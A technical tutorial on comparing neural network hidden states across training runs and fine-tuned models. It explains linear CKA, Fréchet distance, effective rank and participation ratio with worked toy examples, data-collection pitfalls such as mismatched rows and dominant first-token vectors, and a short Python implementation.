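# Comparing neural representations across training runs with linear CKA, Fréchet distance, effective rank and participation ratio

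## Hidden states as clouds of points

Comparing neural representations means measuring how similar the internal workings of two neural networks are when both process the same inputs. Psychologists and neuroscientists make similar comparisons between people and between brains, and *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) groups all of this work under the name "representational alignment". In machine learning, people usually make the comparison because they have trained a model twice, or trained an existing model further, and want to know whether the new model still works the way the old one did. Linear CKA, the Fréchet distance, effective rank and the participation ratio can help answer this. All four start from a table of the numbers a network computes between input and output.

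Models with similar test scores can differ in how well they generalize after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random choices made in training. The final errors all lay within a 5% band. They then trained each model a little further on a new task, estimating angles between cities, and tested it on combinations of cities left out of this extra training. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they pushed the internal activity of two poor models towards that of a good one, accuracy after the extra training rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Teaching the poor models to imitate the good one's outputs left accuracy at about 0.07. The city data are synthetic, but copying internal activity also worked in two ordinary language models, provided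 it was done in deep layers.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that similar outputs don't show whether two models have similar internal activity. If their outputs differ, however, their internal activity must differ somewhere, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference.

### Layers, hidden states and training runs

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each result and passes the new list on. Language models use an architecture called the transformer. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector of $d$ numbers. In the original transformer, $d$ was 512. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech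 and Language Processing*). Each block adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, so the vector still has $d$ numbers after every block.

A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer of a network for one input or token. It has $d$ entries, so it is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points at a given layer, and comparing two networks at that layer means comparing their clouds.

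A training run is one complete training of a model, which starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps to reduce the prediction error, or loss. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of small language models with ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and 154 checkpoints per run. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two outliers among the largest models, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

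*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists architecture, data, loss function, optimizer and later fine-tuning among the things that can vary between runs besides the seed. It treats a change of seed as the smallest of these changes, so the effect of changing the seed is a natural baseline for the effects of the others.

### Why neurons do not match by position

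A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is one entry in the layer's output. For two separately trained networks, subtracting the activation of neuron 7 in one from that of neuron 7 in the other gives a meaningless result.

Suppose someone swaps neurons 7 and 12 in a trained network and moves their incoming and outgoing weights along with them. The next layer adds up the same terms in a different order, and the output stays exactly as it was. *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) gives the general identity, here with $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the weights of two consecutive layers:

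$$W_2\,\pi^{-1}\sigma(\pi W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

The matrix $\pi$ reorders the neurons and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, reordering the neurons before or after applying it gives the same result, and $\pi^{-1}$ then cancels the reordering. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! (512 factorial) equivalent orderings. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that, if the initial weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to end in any reordering of a given network.

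Another approach is to ignore position and search for each neuron's partner. Gurnee and colleagues did this for language models trained from five seeds, correlating every neuron with every neuron of the other models over 100 million tokens. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model passed their threshold for a close counterpart, compared with about 4% in the small one. Matching units has proved easier in image classifiers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to fit another so well that the loss did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

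A transformer's residual stream can be rotated, not just reordered, without changing the model's output, as long as every component that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every component that reads from it undoes the rotation first. The only obstacle is the normalization step in between. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and a rotation does not change that quantity. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains both cases. Like *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), it makes rotation possible with LayerNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

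One small study of small models suggests that rotation explains much of the difference between real training runs, but not all of it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took nine 70-million-weight Pythia models with different seeds and computed the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto another's. If the axes corresponded, this rotation would do almost nothing. The average cosine between an axis and its rotated image was 0.0006, about what a random rotation gives, so the axes are unrelated. For evidence on whether the clouds have the same shape, McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds hidden states from a dictionary of features, to one seed and applied it to another. On the deeper layers it did worse than guessing the average hidden state, but after the rotation it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance. The activity of individual features still correlated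 at only about 0.25 to 0.44 between seeds, which is why rotation can't be the whole explanation.

### Three kinds of comparison

How much of this matters depends on how the two models are related. Checkpoints of a single run share a coordinate system because the later weights were trained from the earlier ones. The same is true of a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, which is a copy trained further on new data. Runs with different seeds have no common coordinate system.

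*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this contrast into a test. The test pairs each hidden unit of one model with its most similar unit in the other, one to one, and checks whether the pairing follows the original numbering. Among 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture, it gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the base model. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same dataset with different initial weights and data order. At every checkpoint, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens, the pairing between these two models looked like chance.

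Coordinates can change during training even when two checkpoints share a starting point. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that within a single run of GPT-2, over 80% of the neurons with a close counterpart in another seed's model still had one at a later checkpoint, which suggests that neurons mostly keep their roles. But the amount of change depends on the interval between checkpoints. McCann compared a middle layer at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run and reported a rotation that works out to an average cosine of about 0.72 between an axis and its image. The autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint failed on the other until McCann applied that rotation. Early and late checkpoints are thus an intermediate case, in which an entry-by-entry difference is meaningful but partly reflects a rotation of the whole cloud.

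### From a table to its matrices

Four inputs, A to D, and two hidden dimensions are enough to show every object that the measures use. The representation matrix $X$ has one row per input and one column per hidden dimension, so it is $n$ by $d$, here 4 by 2. Centering subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column. The averages here are 3 and 2, and the centered matrix, $X_c$, is on the right.

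| Input | $X$, dim. 1 | $X$, dim. 2 | $X_c$, dim. 1 | $X_c$, dim. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The covariance matrix records how the hidden dimensions vary together. It is $C = X_c^\top X_c/(n-1)$. The first dimension has variance $(4+1+1+4)/3 = 10/3$, and so does the second. The products of the two columns are 2, 2, 2 and 2, which gives a covariance of $8/3$:

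$$C = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}10 & 8\\ 8 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the variance of the cloud along one of its principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the cloud is longest, next longest and so on. For this matrix the eigenvalues solve $(10/3-\lambda)^2 = (8/3)^2$, so they are 6 and $2/3$. The eigenvalue 6 belongs to the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, with A and B at one end and C and D at the other, and $2/3$ belongs to $(1,-1)$. The cloud is a thin ellipse with 90% of its variance along one line, which neither column shows by itself.

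The Gram matrix describes the same cloud from the side of the inputs. It is $K = X_cX_c^\top$, the $n$ by $n$ table of inner products between the centered hidden states of every pair of inputs:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}5&4&-4&-5\\4&5&-5&-4\\-4&-5&5&4\\-5&-4&4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

A and B score 4 because they point in similar directions from the centre, while A and D score −5 because they lie on opposite sides. The eigenvalues of $K$ are 18, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing the two nonzero ones by $n-1 = 3$ gives 6 and $2/3$, the eigenvalues of $C$. Both matrices therefore capture the spread of the cloud, but $C$ also keeps its directions in the network's coordinates, while $K$ keeps which inputs lie near each other.

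### What a measure ignores

A measure is invariant to an operation if the operation doesn't change the measure's value. The toy cloud illustrates the effects of the four operations that matter here.

Rotating the centered cloud by 90 degrees turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$. The inner products don't change, so neither does $K$. The 8s in $C$ become −8s because the long axis now lies along $(1,-1)$, but the eigenvalues are still 6 and $2/3$. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of neurons are all orthogonal transformations, which preserve distances and angles.

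Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same number. Doubling every entry multiplies $C$, $K$ and their eigenvalues by four, but the long axis still holds 90% of the variance. Translation adds the same vector to every row. Centering removes that vector, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes, so $C$ and $K$ do not change.

Reordering the inputs is harmless if both models' tables are reordered in the same way. If only one is reordered, row 2 of one table no longer belongs to the same input as row 2 of the other. Reordering a table's rows changes its Gram matrix but not its covariance matrix. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use such a shuffle to find out what score two unrelated tables would get.

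A similarity measure can be too invariant. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, including stretching and shearing, cannot distinguish any two full-rank tables with at least as many dimensions as inputs. They argued for ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling, even though the next layer could undo any invertible linear map. Rotation can matter too. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from dark to bright.

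Two of the four measures compare a pair of clouds. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two clouds' centered Gram matrices and ranges from 0 to 1. The Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution with the cloud's mean and covariance) to each cloud and measures how far one must move and reshape the first Gaussian to obtain the second.

Effective rank and participation ratio each describe a single cloud, so we compare models by computing the measure for each one and looking at the difference. Effective rank uses the entropy of the eigenvalues to count the directions in use, and the count can be fractional. The participation ratio is a similar count that gives more weight to the dominant directions. For the toy cloud, both lie between 1 and 2.

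| Operation on one cloud only | Linear CKA | Fréchet distance | Effective rank and participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Uniform scaling | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Translation | unchanged | changes | unchanged |
| Reordering of inputs | changes | unchanged | unchanged |

Linear CKA between the centered toy cloud and a copy rotated by 90 degrees is 1, a perfect match, while the Fréchet distance is 5.33. If inputs B and C are instead swapped in an unrotated copy, linear CKA drops to 0.22 and the Fréchet distance is zero. A large Fréchet distance between two runs with different seeds may therefore reflect only an arbitrary choice of axes. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, it can indicate a real change that linear CKA would miss.

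## Collecting hidden states that can be compared

Mismatched rows, like the swapped inputs in the toy cloud, are harder to notice with real models because the tables have thousands of rows. The choice of texts, tokens and recording point can also change a result as much as a real difference between the models can.

### The procedure

1. Choose the probe set and save it in a fixed order. Use texts that neither model saw in training.
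2. Run both models on identical token sequences, with dropout (the random silencing of units during training) switched off. If the fine-tuned model expects chat formatting, give the formatting to both models or to neither.
3. Record the hidden states at the same layers, the same point within each layer and the same token positions. Skip padding, the filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length.
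4. Stack the vectors so that row $i$ of both tables comes from the same token of the same text, and save the text number and position of every row.

When Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared five memory-saving training methods with ordinary training in *Beyond Perplexity*, they ran every model on the same 1,000 web texts from a validation set. The recording site within the layer also needs to be specified, because "layer 12" alone doesn't identify a single table of hidden states. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) lists 11 recording sites per transformer layer.

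If two models split text into tokens differently, their rows can't match token by token. One row per text still works.

### Fixed text instead of sampled completions

A language model generates one token at a time and takes each new token as further input. If two models continue the same prompt and their third tokens differ, their later hidden states are computed from different texts, so the tenth hidden state of one has no counterpart in the other. Always picking the most likely token doesn't help, because the texts still diverge the first time the models' most likely tokens differ.

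Teacher forcing solves this problem. The model receives a finished text and computes the hidden state at every position from the text's actual preceding tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that language models are trained this way. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the equivalent for questions with answers, which is to append a prepared answer to the question and run the model once over both.

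Some studies need the hidden states produced while a model generates text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages hidden states over 128 generated tokens, which leaves one row per prompt. Rows from two models would still match by prompt, but they could differ because of differences in the generated text. A cleaner method is to save the text one model generates, feed it to both models, and then repeat with text from the other model.

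### What a comparison without pairing measures

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, describes a pairing failure. ProcGen is a set of video games whose levels a program generates. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 others. The pairing fails if one computes linear CKA between 1,024 screens from training levels and 1,024 from test levels to find out whether an agent's network represents new levels differently, because row $i$ then comes from a different screen in each table.

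The resulting scores looked meaningful all the same. They lay 13 to 86 standard deviations above the scores for shuffled rows. Keshari then ran a control on 512 rows per table, with two kinds of network, IMPALA and FPN. These are the results for the game fruitbot:

| Tables compared | IMPALA | FPN |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test levels, same time steps | 0.259 | 0.081 |
| Training and training levels, same time steps | 0.251 | 0.097 |
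| Training and test levels, one table shuffled | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Training and training levels, one table shuffled | 0.039 | 0.014 |

If the score reflected the difference between levels, replacing the test levels with training levels should have raised it clearly. It hardly moved. Shuffling, which destroys only the alignment in time, cut it by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0. Row $i$ on both sides came from the same time step, and presumably screens from the same stage of a game resemble each other, so the score measured episode timing. In another game, heist, changing only the way of gathering the screens moved the score by a factor of 4.6 for one network and 6.3 for the other. (Shuffled scores stay above zero for reasons that depend on the number of inputs and the participation ratio.)

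Linear CKA would have been valid for comparing the two networks on identical screens. The Fréchet distance is the better choice for comparing training and test levels within one network, because it needs no pairing and both sets of hidden states share a coordinate system. The same problem occurs with text, where pairing the first hundred tokens of one document with the first hundred of another yields a score that partly reflects token position.

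### Which texts

Fine-tuning should change hidden states most on texts from the fine-tuning domain. For example, further training on medical questions may change a model's hidden states on those questions but not on recipes. Unrelated texts show how far the change extends beyond the domain.

Fine-tuning can greatly change hidden states even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating false facts about baking as true. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, recorded the middle layer at the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position. Translating that average back into words gave terms from the training domain, such as "Culinary" for a baking model. The researchers suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary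 text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. A small difference on unrelated text is therefore weak evidence that a more broadly trained model hasn't changed.

The part of such a shift that is the same for every input is a translation, so it would change only one of the four measures, the Fréchet distance.

It makes sense to use both kinds of text and report their results separately. In a merged probe set, the difference between the two topics could be the largest source of variance in both models, and almost any two competent models would share it. The particular texts drawn from a large collection seem to matter less. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images.

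### Last token, all tokens or their mean

Taking the last token gives one row per text. In most language models each token has access only to the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole text, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. But each row then comes from a single token, often a full stop. Keeping all tokens gives many more rows, though neighbouring rows are not independent observations. Averaging over all tokens also gives one row per text.

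Averaging has little advantage in tests of how well a concept can be detected in hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) found that averaging improved sentiment detection by 0.006 to 0.015, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the gains was statistically significant.

Averaging hidden states over each sequence can seriously distort comparisons between clouds. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure of MLP Residual Networks*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained a small network on artificial sequences of 64 tokens, then recorded its hidden states on 64 sequences. The table had 4,096 rows with one row per token, and 64 with one average per sequence. On sequences that linger among a few tokens for a long time, effective rank fell by a factor of 6.5 from the first layer to the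 last in the averaged table, but did not fall in the token table. On sequences that mix quickly, effective rank in the token table fell by a factor of 8.4.

Haggi-Mani and Rish attribute the apparent compression to the data. They argue that a sequence with only a few distinct tokens has an average close to those tokens' vectors, so the 64 averages form a few clusters whatever the network does. This can't fully explain the compression, because the sequences are just as clustered at the first layer as at the last. But both tables came from the same hidden states, so the apparent compression depended on the averaging. In a follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), they kept each token's hidden state as a separate row.

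Text length causes another artefact. Averaging $n$ vectors cancels part of their differences, so the averages of long texts lie closer together, with a spread roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes this effect in comparisons between texts. In comparisons between models, short texts will tend to lie far from the centre in both tables, which gives the tables a shared pattern that has little to do with meaning. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids this.

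### A few huge vectors

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, because a single early token dominated every average. Leaving that token out is the only way to remove the effect.

The cause is common in language models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of six models. Sun and colleagues traced the growth to a few dimensions. One or two early blocks add the huge values, and late blocks subtract them. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the vector's direction is almost the same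 for every input, so it also carries little information about the text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove how much such a vector must dominate. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other rows, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that grows as those rows align with it. Before centering, the top direction holds at least this share of the total squared length:

$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

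If one row is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, the share is at least 99.9%, even with no alignment. The other 999 rows then barely affect the measures.

The toy cloud shows how this affects linear CKA. The centered cloud and its copy with B and C swapped scored 0.22. If we add the row (100, 0), a vector about 45 times as long as the others, to both tables and center again, linear CKA rises to 0.999, although the original four inputs match as badly as before.

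Very high published scores therefore deserve some suspicion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reports a linear CKA of 0.9997, with tokens matched by position, between English sentences and their French translations in the middle layers of Mistral 7B. The model may well represent the two languages alike, but a huge hidden state for the first token in both tables would produce the same score. Matching by position is also a poor way to pair translations, since the fifth token of an English sentence rarely corresponds to the fifth token of the French one.

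Huge vectors can also lower the score. If each table has one huge vector, but for different inputs, linear CKA approaches $1/(n-1)^2$, which is about one in a million for 1,000 inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found something close to this in large image classifiers. Images with blue backgrounds produced by far the longest vectors in one training run, and images with white backgrounds did in a run with another seed. Within each network, these images also made many consecutive layers look nearly identical. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed that pattern in all three runs examined, and 1% was enough in one run.

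Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a similar distortion caused an odd result. Linear CKA between the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01 in the middle layers after training, but about 0.8 when both had random weights. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours gave the trained pair a higher score than the random pair, as expected.

Dropping the first token may not be enough. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) excluded it in two models and still found an average of 6.7 other dominant positions, 43 to 45% of them at punctuation marks, line breaks and similar boundaries. A simple check is to sort the rows by vector length, look at the longest ones and recompute the result without the top 1%. Any row removed from one table must also be removed from the other.

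### Before or after normalisation, raw or unit length

A transformer block normalises each vector before using it. Recording after this step captures the vectors the block uses. In models with RMSNorm, every row then has length $\sqrt{d}$, apart from the effect of a learned weight for each dimension. Recording before normalisation keeps the original lengths, which training may have changed.

RMSNorm without the learned weights gives the same table as scaling raw vectors to length 1, but with every entry multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. This factor doesn't change linear CKA, but it makes the Fréchet distance $d$ times larger, so Fréchet distances from the two versions can't be compared directly.

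Scaling rows to equal length stops any row from dominating by size alone, but the first token still causes problems. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that its normalised vector barely changes from layer to layer, and Sun and colleagues describe it as nearly constant. First tokens from many texts would therefore still form a tight cluster away from all other tokens. In the image classifiers, comparing directions instead of raw vectors weakened the false pattern but did not remove it.

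Comparing raw vectors can also exaggerate the difference between models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 models, the norm of the first token's hidden state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one layer, while in versions without LayerNorm it stays close to that of other tokens. A Fréchet distance between a model with LayerNorm and one without would mostly reflect the difference at that one position.

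A reasonable default is to drop the first token and compute every measure on both raw and unit-length rows. A difference that appears only with the raw rows comes from the lengths of the vectors. Rescaling each column to equal variance is riskier because the result depends on the network's axes, which are arbitrary between seeds.

### What to report

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) is a good model. It gives the averaging rule, the centering, the formula and the numerical precision, and it plots each result beside the difference that a change of seed produces. To repeat a measurement, another person needs:

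- the probe texts in order, with their source, length limit and any chat formatting
- the exact checkpoints and the tokenizer
- the layer and recording point, and whether normalisation came first
- the token positions, the averaging rule and any rows left out
- any rescaling of rows or columns, and the numerical precision
- the result without the longest 1% of rows, and for linear CKA the score after shuffling one table

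## Computing linear CKA and reading its value

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two models' centered representation matrices for the same $n$ inputs. The two models may have different widths.

### Two forms of one formula

The first form uses the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each Gram matrix enters the cosine as a vector of $n^2$ numbers.

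The second form never builds an $n$ by $n$ matrix:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ multiplies one hidden dimension of the second model by one of the first and adds up the products over all inputs. To see that the two forms agree, note that the sum in the first numerator is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $KL$. A trace stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so

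$$\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\text{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)=\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$$

Setting $Y = X$ gives $\lVert K\rVert_F = \lVert X^\top X\rVert_F$, which takes care of the denominator.

For the toy cloud and its copy with inputs B and C swapped, $Y^\top X$ has 6 and −6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 72. The squared entries of $X^\top X$ add up to 328, as do those of $Y^\top Y$, so the denominator is also 328. The score is 72/328, or 0.22. Multiplying the two 4 by 4 Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same numerator, 72.

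The Gram form takes about $n^2d$ multiplications and the cross-product form about $nd^2$, so the cross-product form is cheaper when there are more inputs than hidden dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and a cross-product matrix 17 million. With 1,000 inputs the Gram matrix has only one million. In Python, the cross-product form is short:

```python
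def linear_cka(X, Y):
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    Y = Y - Y.mean(axis=0)
    top = ((Y.T @ X) ** 2).sum()
    return top / (np.linalg.norm(X.T @ X) * np.linalg.norm(Y.T @ Y))
```

It is best to convert hidden states to 64-bit numbers first, because the square of a single large activation can exceed 65,504, the largest value the common float16 format can hold.

The cross-products are sums over inputs, so a program can also add them up batch by batch instead of keeping all the hidden states in memory. For very wide layers, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) introduced an estimator that averages the numerator and the two parts of the denominator over small batches before dividing.

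Kornblith and colleagues, who popularised linear CKA for neural networks in 2019, point out that it equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951. Statistics packages that offer the RV coefficient therefore already compute linear CKA.

### What a linear map does to the score

Rotation, uniform scaling and translation leave linear CKA unchanged, but a general linear map can change it. For example, the invertible map that keeps the vector (2, 1) fixed and sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) turns each row of the original toy cloud's table into the corresponding row of the swapped one. The linear CKA between the two clouds is only 0.22.

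Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity by arguing that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, so stretching a cloud changes what the next layer learns. They also observed that networks with different initial weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the relative variance along different directions carries information.

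Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, multiplied an artificial cloud of points by random invertible matrices and found that linear CKA fell to about 0, even when the matrices' entries had a small mean and standard deviation. Small entries don't by themselves indicate a mild change, because uniform scaling doesn't affect linear CKA. They argue that using a measure unaffected by invertible maps can be reasonable when there are more inputs than dimensions, because the proof that such a measure can't distinguish between tables doesn't apply in that case.

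### A few large directions can decide the score

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula in terms of principal directions. Let $u_i$ be the list of the $n$ inputs' positions along the $i$-th principal direction of the first cloud, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the matching eigenvalue of $K$, which is $n-1$ times the variance along that direction. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the second cloud. Then

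$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The squared term is 1 if the inputs' projections onto the two directions are perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The formula multiplies it by both eigenvalues, so a pair of directions with ten times the variance in each model counts a hundred times as much as another pair with the same squared term.

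In the toy cloud, the long axis (eigenvalue 18) separates A and B from C and D, and the short axis (eigenvalue 2) separates A and C from B and D. Swapping B and C exchanges these two patterns, so the long-axis pattern in one table matches the short-axis pattern in the other. The numerator is therefore $18\times2+2\times18=72$, compared with $18^2+2^2=328$ for a perfect match.

The weighting has a larger effect in realistic clouds. Suppose one direction holds half the variance in each of two models and 500 others share the rest equally. The large direction matches perfectly between the models, and the other 500 are uncorrelated between them. Linear CKA is then 0.998, even though half of each model's variance has nothing in common with the other's.

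Some language models have clouds of this kind. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components hold 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where single activations reach about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo, the same share is spread over hundreds of components, and activations peak at 30 to 40. The same linear CKA value can therefore reflect a couple of directions in Qwen and hundreds in Llama.

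Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different initial weights mainly share the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In the layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. A high score between seeds is therefore good evidence that the networks agree on the main divisions among the inputs, but weak evidence that they agree on finer distinctions. Those finer distinctions can matter. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt that deleting low-variance components can clearly reduce how well a simple classifier performs on the hidden states while barely changing linear CKA.

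A simple check is to remove the top few principal directions from each table and compute linear CKA again. In the example with 501 directions, removing the top one from each table lowers the score from 0.998 to 0. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a language model's hidden states on clean and altered text, removes the five columns with the highest variance before computing CKA. Removing columns works within one model, but the columns are arbitrary between seeds, so it is better to remove principal directions when comparing seeds.

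### Reading values near 1

A score of 0.99 doesn't mean that two clouds are 99% the same. Linear CKA is the cosine of an angle, and a cosine changes very slowly near 1. If both Gram matrices are first scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-\text{CKA})}$:

| Linear CKA | Angle between Gram matrices | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
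| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 1.00 |

A score of 0.99 thus corresponds to a relative difference of 14% between the tables of similarities. *AttnDiff* (2026), a method for detecting whether one language model descends from another, uses a related bound. If a change alters the centered Gram matrix by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its norm, linear CKA drops by at most $2\varepsilon^2$. A 10% change therefore lowers linear CKA by at most 0.02.

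*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that, for small changes to the hidden states themselves, linear CKA likewise drops in proportion to the square of the change. If a little fine-tuning lowers the score from 1 to 0.996, a shift half as large in the same direction would lower it only to about 0.999. Most scores between a base model and its fine-tuned descendant lie close to 1, so the angle or the scaled distance is easier to read than the raw score.

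The angle also helps when comparing three models. Davari and colleagues note that CKA does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. If A and B score 0.94 and B and C also score 0.94, A and C can score as low as 0.77, because each angle is 20 degrees and the two can add up to 40. Adding the two gaps of 0.06 instead would give a mistaken minimum of 0.88.

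### Linear CKA as agreement between decoders

The score compares similarities between pairs of inputs, but it also has a more concrete interpretation. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that it measures how much two models agree when a simple decoder is used to read information out of them.

Choose a target $z$, with one number for each input. A linear decoder predicts it as $Xw$, a weighted sum of the hidden dimensions. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights $w$ that maximise

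$$\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw-\frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the target, and the second penalises large weights with strength $b$. The best weights are $w = X^\top z/(nb)$, so the prediction is $Kz/(nb)$. The same procedure on the second model gives the prediction $Lz/(nb)$. The agreement between the two predictions is their inner product, which is proportional to $z^\top KLz$.

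The last step is to average over many random targets. If the entries of $z$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of $z^\top KLz$ is the trace of $KL$, which is the numerator of linear CKA. The denominator is the product of the square roots of each model's average agreement with itself.

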